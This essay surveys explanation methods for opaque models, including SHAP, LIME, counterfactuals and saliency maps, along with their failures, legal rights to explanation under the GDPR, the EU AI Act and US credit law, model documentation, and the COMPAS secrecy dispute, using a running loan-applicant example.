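Income therefore contributes 6 points and debt 8, which together account for the whole 14-point gap between 6% and 20%. The averaging is necessary because the two features reinforce each other. Low income alone adds 4 points and high debt alone adds 6. The remaining 4 points appear only when the applicant has both, and SHAP splits them equally between the two features.

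The contribution of feature *i* is the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all possible orders of the features, where *S* is the set of features that come before *i* and *v*(*S*) is the prediction based on those features alone. A model with 20 features has about a million such sets, so software often uses a sample of them.

If this applicant's debt fell to a typical level while the income stayed the same, the predicted risk would drop from 20% to about 10%. That is a drop of about 10 points, so a customer would be wrong to read debt's contribution of 8 points as the amount by which paying off debt would lower the risk.

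The contributions also depend on the comparison group. A model that expects two numbers can't run on one, so SHAP commonly fills in the missing feature with values from other people and averages the results. The lender could use all its borrowers for this or, say, only the applicants it refused. Refused applicants might have an average predicted risk of 24%, and the other predictions might then look like this:

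| Information used | Compared with all borrowers | Compared with refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 24% |
| Income only | 10% | 26% |
| Debt only | 12% | 16% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| **Contribution of income** | **+6 points** | **+3 points** |
| **Contribution of debt** | **+8 points** | **−7 points** |

The applicant has more debt than the lender's typical borrower but less than the typical applicant it refuses, so the debt counts against them in the first comparison and in their favour in the second. Both calculations are correct, and if an explanation leaves out the comparison group, the reader can't tell which one it describes.

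### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a small part of the opaque one. For Alice, whose income is £30,000 and whom the bank refused because of an estimated 11% risk, it would work like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of her application, each with slightly different values.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
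3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, to the results.
5. Report the features with the largest weights as the reasons.

The result depends on how closely the copies must resemble Alice. Suppose that, with everything else the same, the model gives her an 11% risk at any income below £45,000 and a 7% risk above it. If the copies stay within £10,000 of her real income, they all get 11%, and LIME's explanation will show that income makes no difference. If they range up to £60,000, the explanation may show income as the main reason.

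A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. To produce one for Alice, whose loan application it rejected, a bank decides which features may change (income, for example, but not age), chooses a way to measure the size of a change, and searches for the smallest change that gets the loan approved. Suppose Alice would get the loan with £15,000 more income or £6,000 less debt. Measured in pounds, the change in debt is smaller. But if incomes typically vary by £20,000 between applicants and debts by £5,000, the change in income is smaller relative to the typical variation, and the bank would tell her about that instead.

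Real data offer a much wider choice of counterfactuals. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common type of opaque model on a standard set of German credit records with 20 features per person. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

One great advantage of counterfactuals is that staff can check them. They can re-enter Alice's application with an income of £45,000 and see whether the model approves it. If it does, the counterfactual is true of that model, though it leaves out nearly everything else about how the model works. This weakens Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, because an explanation short enough to read must be incomplete, but it is false only if it contains unsupported claims.

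The check holds only for the model the bank ran. Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactuals that worked for one credit model on another model that had reached the same decision about the same person. Fewer than half still worked. If the bank replaces its model while Alice is saving, she may reach £45,000 and be refused again.

### Explanations that do not match the model

Many explanations of image models are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes an experiment that compared maps from trained networks with maps from untrained networks of the same design, which had random weights. The maps were strikingly similar, so they could hardly have shown what the trained networks had learned. In a related example from Rudin, the map for why a picture might show a husky looks essentially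 the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

Bordt and colleagues found something similar with SHAP on breast cancer data. They trained one model on the real diagnoses, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models correctly, but a doctor could not have used its explanations to tell which model was accurate.

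Before relying on an explanation method, testers can scramble the model's weights, or retrain the model on scrambled labels, and run the method again. If the explanations hardly change, they carry little information about what the model learned.

Another test, remove and retrain, checks whether the features a method ranks highest really matter. Testers delete those features, train the model again, and see how much accuracy it loses. Suppose the lender's model has an area under the curve of 0.80. If it falls to 0.70 without the five top-ranked features but only to 0.78 without five random ones, the ranking has some support. If it falls only to 0.79 without the top five, either the ranking is wrong or other features carry the same information, as rent and job title might for income. Testers can then delete related features as a group. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*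 (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that users often can't run this test because they have no access to the underlying model.

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model whose reasons are already known. The lender can run SHAP on its old scorecard and compare the results with the printed points. A hospital can ask its supplier to train a copy of the network on scans in which every image showing a bleed has a small mark in the corner. If the copy comes to rely on the mark and the saliency maps don't highlight it, the maps would probably miss a real shortcut too.

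### Explanations that change when the case hardly does

Babic and colleagues warn that changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why. Schuster and Boge describe an experiment in which researchers shifted all the input data by a constant amount. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several kinds of saliency map changed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that methods like LIME, which alter the input, are more prone to this instability than methods that use the model's internal gradients.

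To test whether an explanation is stable, the bank could make 100 copies of Alice's application with incomes within £50 of the real one. If the predicted risk stays at 11% but the main reason changes in 30 of the copies, the bank should leave that reason out of her letter. The bank should also run LIME several times on the original application, because LIME generates its altered copies at random. If the predicted risk varies widely across the bank's 100 copies, the problem is in the model, and a faithful explanation should vary too.

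An explanation method that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable but useless. Schuster and Boge therefore require a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. They allow exceptions because two very different applicants may be refused for the same reason.

### Explanations that suit the owner

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. The developer wants the explanation to be true, while the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

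The bank could give a convenient explanation without lying, by choosing among several explanation methods, the settings of each, and the comparison group, as in the example of the refused applicants. It could also choose among models. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same diabetes data and found that they agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom the models agreed. An owner could therefore pick the model with the more convenient explanations and lose almost no accuracy.

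A model's owner can also make its explanations deliberately deceptive. Many explanation methods run the model on artificial cases unlike any real person, so the owner can change how the model treats those cases without affecting real decisions. The explanations will then describe behaviour that no applicant encounters.

An auditor can make this harder by fixing the method, settings and comparison group before seeing any results, and by generating the explanations independently. The auditor should also compare how the model behaves on real applications and on the artificial ones. Bordt and colleagues accept that a code review could in principle detect some deliberate attacks, but they see no similar way to object to an owner who chose one reasonable model over another. They conclude that an examiner with enough access to test explanations properly would often do better to test the decisions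 directly. For example, if the question is whether the bank treats older applicants worse, the paired applications described earlier will answer it more reliably than explanations will.

### Explanation methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

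The researchers turned such complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one method lists income, debt and arrears as Alice's top three, and another lists debt, income and time at her address, feature agreement is two thirds but rank agreement is zero. Other measures compare the direction of each effect, or the order of features that a user cares about.

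Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of data. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not fall below 60%, because the data had only seven features and any two lists of the top five must share at least three. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 95% when ranking large patches, while two other methods that ranked individual pixels showed almost no correlation.

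Data scientists had no good way to settle these conflicts. The researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares Alice with a group of other people, while LIME tests small changes to her own application. A reviewer should first check whether two methods measure the same thing, and treat a conflict as a warning only if they do.

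Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that their explanations are true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way of training a model so that these methods agree about it more often. This could be useful, but it also means that a supplier can produce agreement on purpose. A reviewer who plans to use agreement as evidence should ask whether the developers trained the model for it.

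### Whether imperfect explanations are worth having

Babic and colleagues think regulators should not require explanations of opaque medical AI. In their view, post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a system works. They also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake, since an approximate explanation can hide the mistake's source. They would rather regulators demand good clinical trials for higher-risk devices.

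They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a system predicted kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (Price, 2025), a review of later work by Babic and the lawyer I. Glenn Cohen, makes a similar distinction. People need to know the true reasons where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but in much of medicine they might give up understanding for better performance.

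*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, Hastings Center Report, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a system's reasoning. Scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are strictly false, and an approximate explanation can similarly give a doctor *functional understanding*, the ability to predict how changing the input would change the output. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions, and another in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI system's output alone. It also acknowledges that explanations have made other teams perform worse.

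Zerilli and co-authors, among others, argue that human experts' stated reasons are often inaccurate too. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject all imperfect explanations. It is less help to a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular method, because doctors' inaccurate explanations don't make a misleading method any safer.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues object mainly to making explanations a condition of approval, and they accept that approximations may help researchers generate ideas. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system does, which builds functional understanding from the system's real outputs. Hatherley and colleagues say that post hoc explanations are no "silver bullet" and should come with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

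A hospital can also measure functional understanding. It can show doctors 20 cases with explanations, then give them 20 new cases and ask how the output would change if, say, the patient were ten years older. If these doctors do no better than others who saw only the outputs, they have learned nothing about the system from the explanations, however convincing those seemed.

Schuster and Boge propose a standard for the explanations themselves. Each method must first pass the test of similar and different cases on its own, and then several methods with the same aim must agree. The individual test comes first because methods that ignore the model could agree with each other for that very reason. An explanation that fails is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong, since there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with. Nobody has yet measured how often explanations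 that pass are right.

### What an explanation adds to evidence of reliability

For someone who already has good test results, an explanation is mainly useful for suggesting what else to test, since it can't lower the system's measured error rate. If SHAP indicates that the lender's model relies heavily on how long applicants have lived at their address, staff can change that entry on 1,000 past applications and count how many decisions are different. The test takes an afternoon, and if it confirms the explanation, staff can then check whether recent movers really are worse risks.

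A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence than a suspicious one. Suppose one in five models of some kind relies on a shortcut, and explanations reveal 60% of those shortcuts but raise a false alarm about 10% of sound models. A suspicious explanation then raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 60%, while a reassuring one lowers it only to 10%. These rates are invented, but the marked-scan test could provide real ones. Sensible-looking explanations from a supplier are therefore a poor substitute for a test at a new hospital.

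Explanations can also help staff decide which changes in conditions to watch for, a decision that is otherwise hard with an opaque system. An interpretable model is much more useful for this than a post hoc method, because its owner can list everything the model depends on, while a post hoc method can miss some dependencies.

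## Working out what explanation affected people are owed

Developers and auditors use explanations to find faults in a system, but a person the system has turned down needs them for other reasons. Alice, the applicant from earlier, may want to know why the bank refused her, what she could change to get a loan, whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal, or whether the bank should be using this model at all.

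### Four things a refused applicant may want

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates three purposes that an explanation might serve. *Recourse* is a way to get a different result in future. *Contestability* is the ability to challenge a past decision and have it reviewed, which depends on information that points to a possible error. *Justification* concerns whether anyone should use the model for any applicant. Simply knowing the reasons belongs on the list too, because a true reason may not help with any of the other three purposes. If the bank refused Alice because she went bankrupt last year, she can neither change nor dispute that, but she may still want to know it.

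| What Alice wants | What would provide it | Does someone have to explain her own result? |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons | The main factors that the model used in her case | Yes |
| A different result | A change she could realistically make that would lead to approval | Yes |
| Grounds to contest | The data the bank held about her, its lending rules, and answers about any fault she suspects | Sometimes |
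| Assurance about the model | Error rates, results for different groups, and evidence that the lending rules are fair | No |

Explaining Alice's refusal can't show that the model is generally reliable, since one case is almost no evidence about an error rate. According to Huang and Grote, developers and the organisations that use a model must show that it is reliable, and the public is entitled to hear that competent experts have checked. But when Alice contests a decision, she has to find the error herself, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't. Huang and Grote therefore require her evidence to show only a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. She doesn't need to prove that the bank must reverse its decision.

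### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European data protection law gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the details were a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. Until then it had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

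The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK had to sue again. The second court noticed that the information CK had received suggested her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the company's explanation.

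The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company must provide it even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The right exists so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, and a list of the model's weights would not help most of them do that.

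The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and to what the regional court in Bayreuth ordered later that year. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

The words "actually applied" matter for opaque models because a separate explanation method can produce a concise, readable account that doesn't match what the model computed. The company would find it hard to defend that account as a description of the procedure it applied.

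The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled out general exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. In practice, the authority can also compare the protected information with what the company told the applicant.

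This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the duty just because another company sends the refusal.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

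Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer reads the 11% estimate and then refuses Alice, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision was not solely automated. The AI Act's current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when the deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

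The deployer must then explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could argue that it need only say that the officer followed the model's estimate and that Alice's income was the main element, not how the model got from her income to 11%. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, wants a more demanding reading, under which deployers must tell people enough to challenge the decision effectively.

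The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment but not critical infrastructure. It does not cover AI in products that fall under Annex I, so a patient generally can't use it to ask about a device that analysed their scan. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law described earlier, did not postpone Article 86. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. But the amending law did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Alice could reply that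 the lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 as well and chose not to.

A further doubt is that the exemption for older systems, described earlier, may cover the bank's current model. For now, an applicant whom a model refused without human involvement has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision.

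The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with credit. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

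For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to pick the principal reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard gives Alice 20 points for income and 30 for debt. If all applicants average 26 and 42, her weakest factor is debt. If those who only just passed average 34 and 38, it is income. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore give her different principal reasons, and both would comply. SHAP results also depend on the comparison group.

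In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator that writes Regulation B, said that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse missing or vague reasons. A 2023 circular, also about complex models, warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons applies whatever their status, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

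### How far counterfactuals meet these duties

Counterfactuals suit the European duty fairly well, since the Court of Justice suggested something like them. They suit the American duty less well, because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not involve the principal reason for it. Suppose an applicant is just above the bank's risk cut-off, mainly because of a low income. Paying off a £500 debt might be enough to get the loan, but the principal reason for the refusal would still be income. A US lender therefore needs to use a method that ranks the factors and check that the ranking is faithful.

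Even for recourse, a true counterfactual may be poor advice, because counterfactuals tend to treat each feature as independent. For example, a person who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for time with the same employer.

Huang and Grote are more pessimistic about using counterfactuals to contest a decision. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To build a discrimination case, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. A PhD might also have got him one, but knowing that would have been no use to him. Even the right counterfactual would not have been enough, because he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and did not affect his work.

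Recourse depends on features a person can change, while discrimination claims usually concern features such as age, race or sex, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. An employer or bank that chooses which counterfactual to send can easily pick one that gives no grounds for complaint.

Checking every suspect feature is hard. A model might reject a black woman and accept her only if she were both white and a man, so changing one characteristic at a time would not reveal the discrimination. With three protected characteristics there are seven combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. If the model never receives an applicant's race, changing it in the record won't affect the decision, although the model may still discriminate through postcodes. Detecting that requires test results for whole groups.

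Other errors call for different remedies. If the bank recorded Alice's debts incorrectly, a copy of the data will reveal the mistake, but a counterfactual about her income won't. Huang and Grote also imagine a man whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The model has learned a sensible pattern, since vegans may get too little iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet could help him show that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

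Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model. Alice could ask what would have happened with a different postcode, then with a different age. She could ask only a limited number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Case workers who know the law and the model would help applicants choose their questions. This seems a better remedy for selective explanations than asking the bank to choose more fairly. It would also be expensive, and Huang and Grote don't settle how much cost is reasonable.

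### Two notices

Here is a letter that would give Alice most of what she might want. The details are invented.

> We have refused your application for a £12,000 loan. A computer model made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The model estimated an 11% chance that you would default within 24 months, and we refuse applicants above 8%. The main reasons were your income and your existing debts, compared with those of applicants we only just accept. The model used only four details. Your income of £30,000 and your four years at your address came from your application. Your debts of £9,000 and your record of no missed payments came from a credit agency's record of 2 November. If any of these details are wrong, you can tell us and we will run your application again. With everything else the same, the model would have approved you with an income of £45,000 or with debts of £3,000.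 We plan to replace the model in June, and these figures may then change. You can ask a loan officer to review this decision until 15 January, and you can send any information you think we missed. The officer can overturn the decision and will reply with reasons within 14 days. If you still disagree, you can complain to the regulator at the address below. Our website gives the model's latest test results, including its error rates for different groups of applicants.

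The next letter is polite and might not contain a single false statement:

> Thank you for applying. We assess every application with advanced AI and a wide range of data, so that our decisions are fair and transparent. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time because your application did not meet our lending criteria. Many factors affect a score, including your financial circumstances and credit history. You can improve your chances by managing your money responsibly. We can send you a technical description of our algorithm on request. We test our model regularly, and it is more than 90% accurate.

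The bank could send the second letter unchanged to every refused applicant, so Alice learns nothing about her own case from it. "Did not meet our lending criteria" is the kind of reason that is insufficient under Regulation B, and the technical description has the same fault as the formula in CK's case. The accuracy figure doesn't help her either, because a model that predicted that every borrower would repay could have the same accuracy.

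Nearly every sentence in the first letter gives Alice something to check or do. The bank can confirm the two suggested changes before it sends the letter. The sentence about the main reasons is the hardest to support. If explanation methods that measure the same thing give conflicting results for Alice's case, the bank doesn't know its main reasons and shouldn't claim to. A US lender can't just leave the sentence out, so it shouldn't use a model to refuse people until it can establish the principal reasons.

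The first letter still wouldn't show Alice whether the model treats people in her postcode unfairly. To find that out, she would have to rely on the published group results or on someone outside the bank who can test the model.

### Whether accurate decisions still call for reasons

Some philosophers hold that the bank would owe Alice reasons even if its model were almost always right. Kate Vredenburgh, whose work Huang and Grote draw on, bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, meaning that people need to understand decisions about them to plan their lives and defend their interests.

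*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) presents Seth Lazar's argument that those who design and run automated systems hold power over others, because these systems increasingly determine what people can find out, what they can have and which options are open to them. On this argument, they owe the people affected reasons good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether that power is legitimate. Showing that a bank's system predicts accurately doesn't meet this demand, because it leaves open whether the bank was entitled to decide by that rule.

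Abiri argues that a system is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its owners exercise their power rightfully. Abiri cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when the authorities explain them clearly. Social media companies let far more people publish, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

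This version has a weakness, because a friendly but false explanation could also make people accept a decision. Alice might stop complaining about a refusal she ought to contest. Lazar's version avoids this problem, since nobody can use false reasons to judge whether power is legitimate.

Under this argument, how much explanation a decision-maker owes should depend on how much power it has. Alice can try another bank, which may use a different model. CK was in a weaker position, because any company that bought the same agency's assessments could have turned her away for the same reason. Someone refused by a benefits office has nowhere else to apply.

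Critics reply that requiring individual explanations costs too much and holds algorithms to a higher standard than other institutions. In earlier work, Grote and Norbert Paulo favoured having independent bodies establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines. Abiri also accepts substitutes where nobody can explain each output. An organisation could publish stable principles for what its system does and will not do, send short letters giving reasons after important decisions, and offer a review that ends in a reasoned reply.

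For some errors, a good procedure is better than any explanation. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refusals result from incorrect data. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, whether or not their data are wrong, the reviewers will see about two of the 40. If the refusal letter lists the data and 60% of the people with errors notice and respond, they will see 24. If the bank asks every applicant to confirm the data before it decides, it could catch nearly all of them without explaining anything about the model. (These figures are invented.)

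Review can't replace recourse, though, because having her last application reviewed doesn't help Alice plan her next one. Review may also achieve little if the reviewer sees only the same 11% estimate and has no basis for disagreeing with it. Reviewers need the applicant's own evidence and the authority to override the model. Huang and Grote object that leaving everything to independent institutions takes away the individual's role, which is much of what Vredenburgh wants to protect.

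A bank that offers review instead of individual reasons should at least find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could add 50 test cases to the review queue, each with a deliberately wrong income figure and documents showing the correct one, and count how many the loan officers correct. If they correct only five, the review is unlikely to help applicants who were refused because of an error, and the bank hasn't given them reasons either.

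## Documenting and disclosing a system that cannot be explained

Checking the bank's model on Alice's behalf depends on what the bank records and who may see those records. The bank can keep and disclose nearly all of them without explaining any of the model's outputs. Even if it can't say why the model gave Alice an 11% risk, it still knows why it bought the model, where the data came from, how often the estimates were wrong and who approved their use.

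### A record for the lender's model

The lender with 36,000 loans a year could keep a record like this one, with longer files behind each entry. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan under £15,000 will miss three monthly payments within 24 months. Staff must not use it for mortgages or business loans. |
| Permitted applicants | Only people the old scorecard would also accept, apart from a pilot of 1,000 others. |
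| Data sources | 72,000 loans from two years without a recession. Income comes from application forms, debts and arrears from a credit agency. There are no outcomes for refused applicants. |
| Design choices | Several hundred decision trees. The best readable model would have let through about 36 more defaults a year. The credit committee's reasons for preferring the trees are on file. |
| Test results | 20,000 later loans: predicted defaults 5.1%, actual 5.5%. Employees (17,600 loans): predicted 5.0%, actual 5.1%. Self-employed (2,400 loans): predicted 6.0%, actual 8.5%. |
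| Known failures | The model underestimates risk for self-employed people, so a loan officer decides those applications. |
| Versions | 1.1 from 2 March to 14 June. 1.2 since 15 June, retrained after the agency changed how it reports arrears. Staff can still run both. |
| Logs | For each application: inputs, version, estimate, cut-off, decision and any change by an officer. |
| Responsible people | The head of credit risk approves each version. The complaints manager corrects data and arranges reviews. |
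| Incidents | On 9 May the agency sent debts in pence instead of pounds for 212 applicants, and the model wrongly refused 61 of them. The lender reassessed all 212. |
| Explanation | Nobody can follow how the model combines its inputs. The reasons in refusal letters come from a separate method, which staff test every quarter. |

The overall test result alone would have hidden the problem with self-employed applicants.

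Different readers need different parts of the record, and some need more than the record:

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (user) | When to question an estimate | What the estimate means, and the applicants for whom it is weak |
| Applicant (affected person) | Whether to correct, contest or reapply | Their own data, the reasons and the way to get a review |
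| Lender (deployer) | Whether to use the model | The whole record, and the supplier's tests and update notices |
| Auditor | Whether the record is true | A working copy of the model, the test data, the logs and staff to question |
| Regulator | Whether the lender is obeying the law | The record, the audit findings, the incidents and the power to demand more |
| Public | Whether this way of lending is acceptable | The purpose, results by group, serious incidents and the number of refusals overturned |

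An auditor who receives only the record can check that it is complete but not that it is accurate, so the lender should also give the auditor the means to repeat the tests the lender ran.

### Secrecy and complexity in the COMPAS dispute

People often cite COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, as an example of an algorithm too complex to understand. It uses answers to 137 questions about a defendant to produce scores from 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), has never published the weights. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) treats complexity and secrecy as separate faults, and the evidence suggests that secrecy is the more serious one.

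Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether a prediction needs so much information. They gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled answers were 67% correct, against 65.2% for COMPAS. They also fitted simple formulas to the data. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a formula using seven facts about each defendant was right in 66.6% of cases, against 65.4% for COMPAS, and one using only age and number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

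Equivant made three objections in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. The first was that the risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 answers are used to assess a defendant's needs. This is at least partly right. The published formula for the violence score has five inputs, though three are subscales that together draw on up to 26 answers.

The company's second objection was that the researchers had probably tested the two-fact formula on the data they used to build it, which would make it look more accurate than it is. This probably made little difference, because a formula with only two inputs can't closely fit chance patterns in thousands of cases. The company made a stronger point when it said that nobody had tested the formula on defendants from elsewhere.

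Its third objection was that equal accuracy confirms that COMPAS works, because its area under the curve reaches 0.70, a level the field increasingly accepts. That may be true, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one that predicts equally well.

A replication supports the finding about simple formulas more than the one about untrained people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got similar results on the original data: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple formula. But the people had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. When the task was to predict violent crime, and nobody told them how they were doing, they got 60% right, while COMPAS and the simple formula both got 89%. (Only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for violence, so predicting that nobody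 would be also scores 89%.)

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to establish how COMPAS uses age. The company's guide for practitioners contains an equation in which each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker checked this using defendants with no known criminal history, whose scores should depend on little besides age. They estimated that each year lowers the raw general score by 0.056 until about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. ProPublica's journalists had assumed a constant effect when they concluded that COMPAS depended on race, so that conclusion may be wrong. Only the company can settle the matter, because the researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers.

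*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company's reply. The company called the equation a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. According to the critics, the company also described the model as logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs.

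If that is correct, the company could remove most of COMPAS's opacity by publishing a page of numbers. That would not work for the lender's model, which has several hundred trees.

Agency access also does not help the defendant. In Wisconsin, the sentencing report must include a warning that the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long criminal records and low scores but could not tell whether the scores were mistakes, and a defendant who suspects a mistake cannot tell either.

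### Buying a model from a supplier that keeps secrets

A hospital, court or lender that buys a model should ask the supplier for everything in the sample record, plus notice of updates, reports of incidents at other customers, and permission to test the model and show it to an auditor. Article 13 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to provide some of this. If a supplier refuses, the buyer can sometimes get the same assurance by testing.

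Researchers have done this with COMPAS. Severson's draft report for a jail in New Mexico, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), describes the weights as still proprietary, although Rudin and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the company was trying to publish its model under patent. Severson compared the tool's security classes with misconduct during 40,170 stays in the jail. Staff recorded misconduct in 26.6% of maximum-security stays and 9.9% of minimum-security ones. The classes look less predictive after accounting for length of stay, because maximum-security stays were nearly three times as long on average. Per 1,000 people held for 30 days, there were 276 incidents in the maximum class and 235 in the minimum class.

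The area under the curve was 0.585 for the three broad classes that Severson tested, though the full scores might do better. The jail learned this without seeing the weights, but it still can't learn which answers put a particular prisoner in a higher class, or whether the software added them up correctly.

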